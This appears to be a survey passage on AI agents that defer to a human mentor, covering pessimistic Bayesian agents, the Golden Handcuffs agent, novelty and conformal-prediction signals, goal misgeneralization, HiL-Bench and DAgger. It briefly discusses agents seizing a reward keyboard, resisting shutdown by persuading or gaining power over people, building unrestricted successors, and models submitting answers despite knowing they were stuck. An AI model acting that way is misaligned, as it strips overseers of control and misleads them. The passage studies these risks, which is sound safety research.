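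Participants in the debate about *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* returned several times to the computation this requires. One expected efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many at once could multiply the computation needed for each decision. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* applies Bayesian updating to the process that selects models, and the models themselves may be anything. Another participant first complained that the paper had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian, but later withdrew the charge. This critic still thought that most of the danger lies in how ordinary network training differs from Bayesian updating.

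Cohen and colleagues took the idea of trusting the least favourable of several leading models from a Bayesian agent that maximizes reward pessimistically. In practice, an ensemble of a few separately trained networks can replace the leading models. Running five networks takes little compute, but no theorem here guarantees that any of them predicts the technician correctly in a corridor unlike those in the training data.

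## Handing over control when the agent expects the worst

A robot that only imitates the technician never finds a shorter route than the ones she takes. It could find one by pursuing reward itself, but then it has to decide how much to explore. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption, an agent that explores enough to guarantee the best result everywhere ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

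Their theorem is about *asymptotically optimal* agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate), its future reward approaches the most it could still earn from its current position. Even an agent stuck in Hell meets this mild requirement.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Suppose the robot has driven at full speed into the lift doors 100 times and gained nothing. Imagine a second basement, identical to the first except that the 101st collision brings the highest possible reward forever after. The robot can't tell from its observations which basement it is in. If it never hits the doors again, it will permanently fall short of the best possible result in the second basement, which contradicts the guarantee. So it has to try a 101st time, and by the same argument a 102nd.

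If every attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the robot, its chance of surviving is below 1 per cent after 500 attempts and zero if the attempts never end. It can survive indefinitely only if its opportunities to try stop, for example because someone locks it in a cupboard. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

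The assumption, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's expected future reward in the true environment never approaches the maximum. An agent that already expected nearly the maximum reward could stop exploring, since it could gain almost nothing more from the imaginary basement. Even without this assumption, the theorem's conclusion holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

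As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching her, the more likely it is to give her control. This probability goes to zero over time, and the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as she would. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee gave her control on about 7 per cent of the steps, and its average reward was higher than hers and those of three asymptotically optimal agents.

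However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, so it can still enter a trap if those beliefs are wrong.

### Judging each plan by its worst plausible outcome

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious when it acts for itself as well. The agent has a list of world-models that each predict the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. Like the later imitation learner, it ranks its models by current weight. It selects models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β, then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

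Suppose the robot has three models and two possible routes:

| | Weight | Reward from the usual route | Reward from a new shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second model | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third model | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary reward maximizer takes the shortcut, which is worth about 0.82 on average. With β = 0.95, the robot keeps the first two models, and the shortcut is worth only 0.1 in the worst case, so the robot takes the usual route. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first model and takes the shortcut.

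Such an agent hardly explores, so it needs a mentor. Before each step, the robot randomly draws one world-model and one model of the technician, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward she would earn in that world. It lets her act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. If the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.6 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it hands over control with 15 per cent probability. It also hands over whenever all its plans have a worst case of zero.

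If the lists contain the true environment and the technician's true policy, the robot's expected reward is eventually at least as high as hers, and the probability that it asks her for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be the robot pulling out the plug of a ventilator. One model on the list matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models predict exactly the same observations, so the weight of the gloomy one stays a fixed fraction c of the true one's. If the gloomy model is among the leading ones, every plan that starts by causing E has a worst case of zero, and the robot either chooses another plan or hands over. The probability that the robot is ever the first to cause E is at most

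(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, keeping this below 1 per cent takes a β of 0.9999999. Nobody has to describe E to the robot, or even recognize it when it happens. But some program must be able to check for E within the computing limits that apply to the models on the list.

This proof and the harm theorem both use an imaginary world that matches the real one until something new happens. In the harm theorem, that world then turns into Heaven, so an agent that must not rule out any possibility has to try the new thing, whereas in this proof it turns into Hell, so the agent avoids the new thing.

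The theorem covers only the action that completes an event. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to prefer heads, whatever β is. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent in charge. When β is close to 1, the agent is unlikely to complete E itself. Instead, its choices probably bring the observer close to 99 per cent certainty, and the mentor then completes E when one of her ordinary tosses comes up heads.

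### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), simplifies the 2020 agent, which they consider more complicated than necessary both in how it is pessimistic and in when it asks for help. Their own agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, and its caution comes from the range of rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new but believes it could lose a great deal.

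The agent's *predicted value* is a weighted average of all future rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on, this value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, that threshold is 0.2 per cent.

At every step t, unless a mentor period is already running, the agent does the following:

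1. It calculates the highest value it can expect. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes the step.
2. Whatever the value, with probability η(t) a randomly chosen mentor takes control for the next H(t) steps.
3. If neither rule applies, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The first rule is for safety. The second lets the agent learn how much reward the mentors would get, including from strategies that take a while to produce any.

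The main performance theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, leaving out mentors that the agent almost never selects. For any ε above zero, the theorem bounds the number of steps among the first T at which that mentor could expect at least ε more than the agent. This number grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Frequent mentor periods take up many steps, some of them under mentors who are not the best, while rare ones leave the agent with poor predictions of what the mentors would earn. The exponent 2/3 comes from starting a period at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which makes the losses from these two problems grow at about the same rate.

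Each comparison starts from wherever the agent is at the time, so the performance theorem alone wouldn't rule out the agent entering Hell. The safety theorem is needed to rule that out.

A large L also weakens the performance theorem. The full bound limits the sum of squared shortfalls, which can't exceed T anyway because each shortfall is at most 1. One term of the bound is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term alone is larger than T until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰, so the bound adds no information for shorter runs.

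### What makes an event simple

The safety theorem gives the agent a prior that covers every environment a program can simulate, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program. Suppose the shortest program that can check for E is K bits long. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a constant C that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one allows no small probability of failure, and the required L doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is.

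The proof measures novelty by *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the start and halts at exactly the given moment. At the junction by the loading ramp, the technician always turns right if the brightness is above 0.95. After a million steps, the robot considers turning left there. A short program can pick out this moment by halting at the first left turn above 0.95. If the robot is instead about to make its 300,417th left turn at an ordinary junction, a program that singles out this turn by counting has to contain that number, which takes about 27 bits. The first program is shorter, so the turn toward the ramp counts as more novel. The distance test would measure only how far the junction is from earlier ones.

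Each program that halts at a given moment corresponds to a world that behaves normally until then and gives a reward of −L forever after. If the program is short, that world has noticeable weight in the prior, and no observation so far has counted against it. The predicted value therefore falls to −1 or below at moments when a short program halts, and a mentor takes over. The predicted value also falls this low just after a mentor first causes E, so she keeps control and can take precautions or shut the agent down.

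A single precedent doesn't necessarily free the agent to cause E itself. It can cause the nth occurrence only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K + C)

If L is 1,024 times the required minimum, the mentors have to cause the first 37 occurrences.

### How long the mentor stays in charge

Ebtekar and Cohen prove their performance theorem for the schedule η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead and H(t) is ln t / 0.06. Near step one million, a period starts with probability 1 per cent, so the robot acts for 99 steps on average before the technician takes over for about 230. She therefore controls the robot for about 230 of every 329 steps, or 70 per cent of the time. The table counts only these random periods and assumes that the robot makes ten decisions a second.

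| Near step | Robot's own steps between periods | Length of a mentor period | Mentor's share of steps | Running time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 99 | 230 | 70% | 28 hours |
| One billion | 999 | 345 | 26% | 3 years |
| One trillion | 9,999 | 461 | 4% | 3,200 years |

The mentor's share of control goes to zero, as the paper claims, but a technician who has worked with this robot day and night for three years still drives it a quarter of the time. A guarantee that holds in the limit means that her share will eventually fall below any given level, but this may not happen during the life of the robot or the hospital. To plan her shifts, the hospital needs a figure for her share over the number of steps it expects the robot to take.

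Starting periods a tenth as often would cut her share near step one million to about 19 per cent and leave the exponent 2/3 unchanged, but it would make one term in the performance bound a hundred times larger. Her share rises if the robot needs to look further ahead, and with a discount factor of 0.999 it is about 96 per cent near step one million.

The safety handovers come on top of this. Over an endless run, their expected number is at most

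L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1/1,000, that is about 690,000 steps. This total is finite, so it doesn't affect the mentor's share in the limit, but it grows in proportion to L, and L has to double for every extra bit in the description of E.

The safety theorem also implies that many of these handovers come at the beginning. "The robot takes an action" is a simple event that occurs at every step, so the mentors have to cause its early occurrences too. Suppose a program that checks for the dangerous event is b bits longer than one that checks for any action. If L is just large enough to rule out the dangerous event, the robot can't act on its own until it reaches a step n where n · (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds 2ᵇ. The constant C cancels out.

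| Extra bits (b) | Steps before the robot can first act | Time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 million | 3 days |
| 40 | 1.2 billion | 4 years |
| 60 | 480 trillion | 1.5 million years |

Thirty bits is about four characters of text. With that much protection, the technician's share near step one million is 100 per cent instead of 70. A programming language with the right concepts built in would shorten the descriptions of some hazards. But someone would have to know which concepts to include, and the theorem was attractive because it didn't require anyone to foresee the hazard.

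### Good surprises, borrowed situations and successors

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior includes every program. Ebtekar and Cohen point to recent work suggesting that neural networks approximate this kind of inference, and hope that existing training methods could produce a practical version. They report no experiments, and say experiments are needed to determine whether any value of L gives both acceptable safety and performance. The 2020 agent can restrict its list to models that run within a time limit, but it is still far too slow unless the list is very simple.

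The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor can reach some level of performance, and that level is simple to describe, the agent will never reach it either. This undercuts the main reason for letting it pursue reward. Cohen and Hutter expected a pessimistic agent to outdo a human by exploiting patterns that people overlook, though they offered only an informal argument. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

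It is hard to establish that mentors will act safely, because they take over in situations they didn't create. A technician who would never drive the robot onto the ramp may have no good move if the robot is already rolling down it when she gets control. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study whether mentors can avoid bad events from such starting points.

Pessimism may also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who types in a score. The agent could model its reward as the number typed or as the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the operator would be unhappy and the second model would predict a low reward. Cohen and Hutter warn that this is only an informal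 argument, and that reassuring arguments deserve more suspicion than worrying ones.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent to an older proposed agent that accepts being switched off because it plans as if its off button will never work. If that older agent learns that people expect the button to work, it may try to change their minds or gain power over them. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise plans as if it will never have to hand over control, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because a drop in its own predictions triggers the handover. They don't solve the problem that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop.

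## Detecting unfamiliar situations with a trained network

The distance test needs an accurate measure of how similar two states are, and the Bayesian agents need a list of models that includes the true one. A real robot usually has neither. It has a neural network trained on camera images, so it has to judge familiarity by a number computed from that network or from a second one. It asks the mentor for help when that number crosses a threshold.

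### Four kinds of warning signal

A network that chooses turns gives each turn a score, called a *logit*, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for straight on become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The robot can ask for help when the highest probability is low, when the two highest are close, or when the probabilities are spread evenly, which means their *entropy* is high. It can also use the highest logit, which is a different signal because adding 5 to every logit raises the highest logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

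These signals take almost no computation, but they measure how strongly the network prefers one turn and don't show whether it has experience of similar junctions. Suppose the network has learned that the technician is more likely to turn left when the left-hand corridor is brighter. It is least confident near her brightness cutoff of 0.3, where a wrong turn does little harm. By the glass door to the loading ramp, where the brightness is 0.97, it is more confident than almost anywhere else, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

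Distance in a *feature space* is closer to what the theorems assume. Features are the intermediate numbers a network computes between the image and the logits. *Deep SVDD*, a widely used anomaly detector, learns to map ordinary observations as close as possible to one central point, and scores a new observation by its distance from that point. Its input can be the raw image or the features of the robot's own network. The features may leave out whatever didn't matter in training. If every floor in training was dry, a wet corridor and a dry one can have the same features and so the same score. The raw image does contain the puddle, but a puddle changes fewer pixels than a new coat of paint, so the paint may raise the score more.

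With an *ensemble*, the hospital trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and the robot asks for help when they choose different turns. Like the brightness cutoffs at the ramp, the networks can all make the same mistake. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tried a variant with a language model that plans for a robot arm. The model answered each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and the share of answers that chose an option served as that option's probability. This took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the correct option, so that option got a probability of zero.

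A separate network can also estimate the chance that the robot will fail if it carries on alone. It is trained on recorded runs, each labelled with how it ended. If the robot got stuck in 20 of 1,000 similar runs, the estimate should be about 2 per cent. The estimate can warn of a junction that is familiar but difficult, which no measure of novelty does. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier agent that asked for help where it predicted that a state or action might be irreversible. But the network needs examples of failure, and a hospital where no robot has fallen down the stairwell has no recordings of such a fall. In a new kind of corridor, the estimate and the robot's choice of turn are also equally untested.

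### Setting a threshold from a query budget

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of calls the technician can take. Suppose she can take 500 in 10,000 junctions, or 5 per cent. The hospital sends the robot past 1,000 ordinary junctions, records its highest probability at each, and sorts the results. If the 50th lowest is 0.62, the robot asks whenever its highest probability is below 0.62. For entropy or distance, where high values signal an unfamiliar situation, the threshold is the 50th highest value.

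The 0.62 threshold keeps calls within the budget only while new junctions resemble the recorded ones. In a newly built wing, the robot's confidence might be below 0.62 at 30 per cent of the junctions, and the technician would then get 3,000 calls instead of 500. She can't answer them all, but a good signal should produce more calls in an unfamiliar place. It would be more worrying if the robot made many new mistakes in the wing and still asked for help at only 5 per cent of the junctions.

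### Conformal prediction

A budget limits calls to the mentor but gives no guarantee about errors. *Conformal prediction* uses recorded cases with known answers to set the threshold so that the robot's shortlist rarely omits the correct action.

Suppose the hospital has nine recorded junctions, and the network gave the technician's turn these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15

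The hospital wants her turn to be on the shortlist at least 80 per cent of the time. With N recorded cases and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the kth highest probability, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth highest probability, 0.40. At a new junction the robot shortlists every turn with a probability of at least 0.40. It acts alone if the list has exactly one entry and asks otherwise.

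| Left | Right | Straight on | Shortlist | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | left | turns left |
| 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | left, right | asks |
| 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | empty | asks |

Ranking the new junction with the nine recorded ones, by the probability the network gives to the correct turn, shows why this works. If all ten are independent draws from the same distribution, the new junction is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is among the top eight 80 per cent of the time, and its correct turn then reaches the threshold. The argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be accurate. Poor ones lower the threshold, which lengthens the shortlists and makes the robot ask more often.

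The 80 per cent is an average over both new junctions and different sets of recorded cases. With one particular set of nine, the true rate could be lower, and there is about a 7 per cent chance that it is below 60 per cent. Ren and colleagues use 400 recorded cases and tighten the threshold so that the promised rate holds for their particular set with 99 per cent probability. Promising 85 per cent by this method requires calibrating for roughly 89 per cent.

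The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard junctions. If the robot asks at 60 junctions out of 100, all 20 permitted errors could fall among the 40 where it acts alone, making it wrong at half of them. A detour and a fall also count equally as errors. The hospital could demand an error rate of one in 10,000, but this requires at least 9,999 recorded cases. With fewer, the rule gives no usable threshold, so the robot has to shortlist every turn and ask every time.

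New situations break the assumption that all the cases come from the same distribution. If none of the nine recorded junctions had a glass door, the junction by the ramp may not come from the same distribution as they did, and it could rank last every time. The guarantee therefore covers unusual junctions only as often as they occurred in the hospital's sample. It doesn't cover new kinds of situations, which are the reason the robot was given a mentor.

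### KnowNo and its successors

Ren and colleagues built their planner, KnowNo, around this method. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and its probabilities for the five letters are the confidences. Using letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which have lower total probabilities than short ones even when equally sensible. If the shortlist doesn't have exactly one entry, a person chooses.

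In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps aren't independent draws. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest confidence at any step. A task whose steps have confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.5. The guarantee then applies to whole tasks, provided new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

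They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. They compared it with a simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence reaches a set level. They tuned the simpler method to make equally good plans.

| | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
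|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly, but it asked for help at least once in nearly every trial. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent, its plans were right 87 per cent of the time, and the robot completed about three quarters of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan, that the text given to the language model describes the objects properly, and that the person answers faithfully. When Ren and colleagues switched the language model to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two answer letters, the plans were still right 87 per cent of the time, but the share of trials with a question rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

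Most of KnowNo's questions are about what the person wants, which can be unclear even in a familiar kitchen. The conformal guarantee suits vague instructions much better than new kinds of hazard, because a hospital or household can collect examples of vague instructions in advance.

Later work has kept the conformal step and tried to improve the confidences that go into it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robotics paper about choosing between candidate motions of a robot arm, points out that poor confidences produce long shortlists and too many requests. In its method, a model that handles both images and text lists what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then judges the candidate motions under each one. The paper reports high coverage with fewer requests. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the movements of a robot searching for an object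 in buildings it has never visited. The guarantee holds only if these buildings come from the same distribution as the buildings used for calibration.

### Asking after the mistake

Trinh and colleagues tested several of these signals in situations that really were new to the agent. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, but it could be anywhere in the test. An agent trained this way tends to jump over the coin and run to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this version of the game, found that the problem shrinks when the coin's position varies more in training.

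The mentor was a second program, trained on the changed levels. When the agent asked for help, the mentor chose the agent's action for one step. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Trinh and colleagues compared seven signals on 1,000 levels, with thresholds at various percentiles of the values seen in training. Five signals used the agent's action probabilities: the probability and logit of the most probable action, the probability and logit of the sampled action, and the entropy. The other two were Deep SVDD scores, one for the raw image and one for the agent's features.

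At equal rates of asking, the average scores came out in this order:

- All seven signals beat the agent without help, even when it asked very rarely.
- The five action signals did about equally well. Deep SVDD did only slightly better than these on raw images, and clearly better on the agent's features.
- An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better than the five action signals, and about as well as Deep SVDD.

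With the action signals, the agent mostly asked for help when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, so help usually came after the mistake. Late help still raised the score, presumably because an agent in CoinRun can sometimes turn back, whereas a robot that has already fallen down the stairwell gains nothing by asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it brought in the mentor before the agent had passed the coin.

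A threshold at the 20th percentile in training made the agent ask on very nearly 20 per cent of the steps in the changed levels, and the match was similarly close at other percentiles. This suggests that the agent was about as confident overall in the changed levels as in training.

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the changed levels with the mentor available, which a real agent could not do. Both did far better than every other method and better than the mentor playing alone. The first rule saw the raw image, and asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second rule saw only the agent's features, and asked on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. The second rule had learned to ask near ledges, where the mentor could direct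 the jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no threshold on those features could make the agent ask because the coin had moved.

### Learning to defer

An agent trained on CoinRun has seen ledges before. Asking for help at one is still useful because the mentor's next move is likely to be better than the agent's. A rule based on this comparison is an example of *learning to defer*. The rule estimates how well the agent and the mentor would each do, and the agent calls the mentor if the mentor's advantage is large enough to justify the call. In the hospital, suppose a call is worth making if it raises the chance of success by at least 2 percentage points.

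| Junction | Robot alone | Technician | Novelty rule | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly painted corridor | 98% | 98% | asks | acts |
| Familiar narrow doorway | 90% | 99% | acts | asks |
| Corridor in total darkness | 50% | 50% | asks | acts |

The deferral rule avoids a pointless call about the paint and gets help at the doorway. In the dark, the technician sees the same black image as the robot, so her answer is no better than its guess. Neither should choose a turn, so the robot would need the option of waiting. The main difficulty with deferral is obtaining the two percentages. Estimating the technician's success requires records of her decisions in similar places, which don't exist for a new hazard. Novelty, however, can be measured without knowing anything about her.

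In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) build this comparison into the score of their benchmark, YRC-Bench. Each step under the mentor's control lowers the score by a fraction α of the average reward per step. When α is 0.2, handing over control for one step is worthwhile if it raises the total expected reward by more than a fifth of an average step's reward. They scored each asking rule over a range of α values in 19 environments made up of grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks.

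The agent has no access to the mentor before the test, so it can't set its threshold by practising with her. Danesh and colleagues set the threshold by simulating the interaction on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained copy of the agent takes the agent's role, and the fully trained agent takes the mentor's. Methods that used this simulation achieved the best score in 14 of the 19 environments.

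No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again hard to beat. The confidence signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done at least as well as they did in the earlier CoinRun study. Danesh and colleagues ran the detector with its default settings and tested no other detector, so this is weak evidence against novelty detection in general. (An appendix also describes the detector's rule the wrong way round, with the agent handing over when the anomaly score is low. If that is more than a slip of the pen, the comparison needs repeating.)

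To approximate the best possible rule for when to ask, a network was trained with access to the mentor and the test environment. The practical methods performed nearly as well as this trained rule in three environments, including a grid with deadly lava, where the agent was confident on safe ground and uncertain at the edge. On the robot-arm tasks, no practical method matched even the weakest version of the trained rule. In a packing task, the scores were 0.73 for the practical methods and 0.83 for the trained rule. In the other four tasks, the trained rule led by at least 21 to 40 per cent, depending on the task.

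Better thresholds would not close most of this gap. When Danesh and colleagues chose the threshold under the true test conditions instead of in rehearsal, scores hardly changed in most environments. Replacing the threshold rule with the trained network improved scores substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A single threshold on a single number seems too simple a rule, at least for these tasks. In 15 environments, the trained network also did better with the raw image than with only the agent's internal numbers, which is consistent with the missing coin example.

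### Language-model agents that can ask a person

Agents built on language models can ask a question in words instead of requesting one action, and commercial coding agents have a tool for this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how well agents use it. They took 300 database and software tasks and removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary details in each. For example, one task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask any number of questions. A language model answered in place of a person, giving the missing detail if the question was about it and replying "irrelevant question" if not.

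The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| | Database, all details given | Database, has to ask | Software, all details given | Software, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The drop is so large partly because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14 per cent. If Opus resolved each gap independently with a probability of 61 per cent, it would resolve all four in a typical task 14 per cent of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time, close to the measured 39 per cent. On the software tasks, no model resolved more than 36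 per cent of the gaps. All four models date from early 2026 and have since had successors.

The two GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, as the CoinRun agent did. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect that something was missing. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so better detection alone would not have helped in those cases.

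Many gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. When Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions but not look at the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps, but one that waits too long may already have built on a wrong guess.

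*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports when models ask questions on their own initiative during office tasks with incomplete instructions, based on 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

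Training can improve this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. On tasks held back from training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Counting only the first two rewards, a question has a positive expected reward if it has more than a one in four chance of identifying a gap, and the final reward lowers that threshold. The penalty has to be larger if interruptions burden the person more than a penalty of 0.1 reflects.

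## Training on the mentor's answers

A request for help saves the mentor work later only if her answer changes what the robot does next time. The algorithm with the distance test stores each answer and looks it up. A neural network instead learns from examples that each pair a state with the mentor's action there. What it learns depends heavily on who was in control when those states came up.

### Why copying recordings goes wrong

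The simplest training set consists of recordings of the technician steering the robot. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to predict her action in each recorded state. Suppose it errs in only one in 10,000 of the states she visits. When the robot makes its first mistake, it may end up closer to a wall than she ever steered it. The recordings contain nothing like this, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and each new mistake takes it further from the recorded states.

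*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound for this drift. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the mentor with probability ε in the states she visits, then the robot's total loss over T steps exceeds hers by at most T²ε. The robot has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and after that mistake it may lose up to 1 at each remaining step.

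They cite an example in which errors do grow this way. A program predicts a sequence of symbols, each from the one before. If it always sees the correct previous symbol, it makes one mistake per 100 symbols on average. If it has to rely on its own previous prediction, one mistake makes all the following predictions wrong until a second mistake corrects them. The formula for this example then gives about 29 wrong predictions in 100 symbols.

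### DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The technician steers, and a network learns from the recordings.
2. The network steers the robot.
3. The technician goes through the states the robot reached and gives the action she would have taken in each.
4. The network learns again from all the examples collected so far.
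5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the network that does best in a final test is the result.

A robot that drifts toward the wall now gets examples of how to steer away from it. With enough rounds, its total cost exceeds the technician's by at most about uTε plus a constant. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the technician takes over immediately after it, and ε is the lowest error rate of any single policy in the class on the states collected across all rounds. Those states are more varied than the technician's own, so this ε may be larger than the one for copying. The table sets both error rates to one in 10,000 and leaves out the constant.

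| Steps in a run (T) | Copying | DAgger, quick recovery (u = 5) | DAgger, no recovery (u = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

DAgger's bound for the longest run is 2,000 times lower than the bound for copying if the technician can correct a mistake within a few steps, but the two bounds are the same if she can't correct it at all.

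Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With copying, recording more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the copying program often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

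### Handing over the controls

DAgger needs the mentor's answer for every state the learner reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this soon exhausts a human driver, who also steers poorly when the car doesn't respond. Their method, SafeDAgger, puts the mentor in control only in states where the learner is likely to go wrong, and trains only on those states.

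A second network, the safety policy, uses the driving network's features to predict whether the driving network's steering angle would differ from the mentor's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the mentor drives until the safety policy predicts a smaller difference. The threshold initially classed about a fifth of the examples as unsafe.

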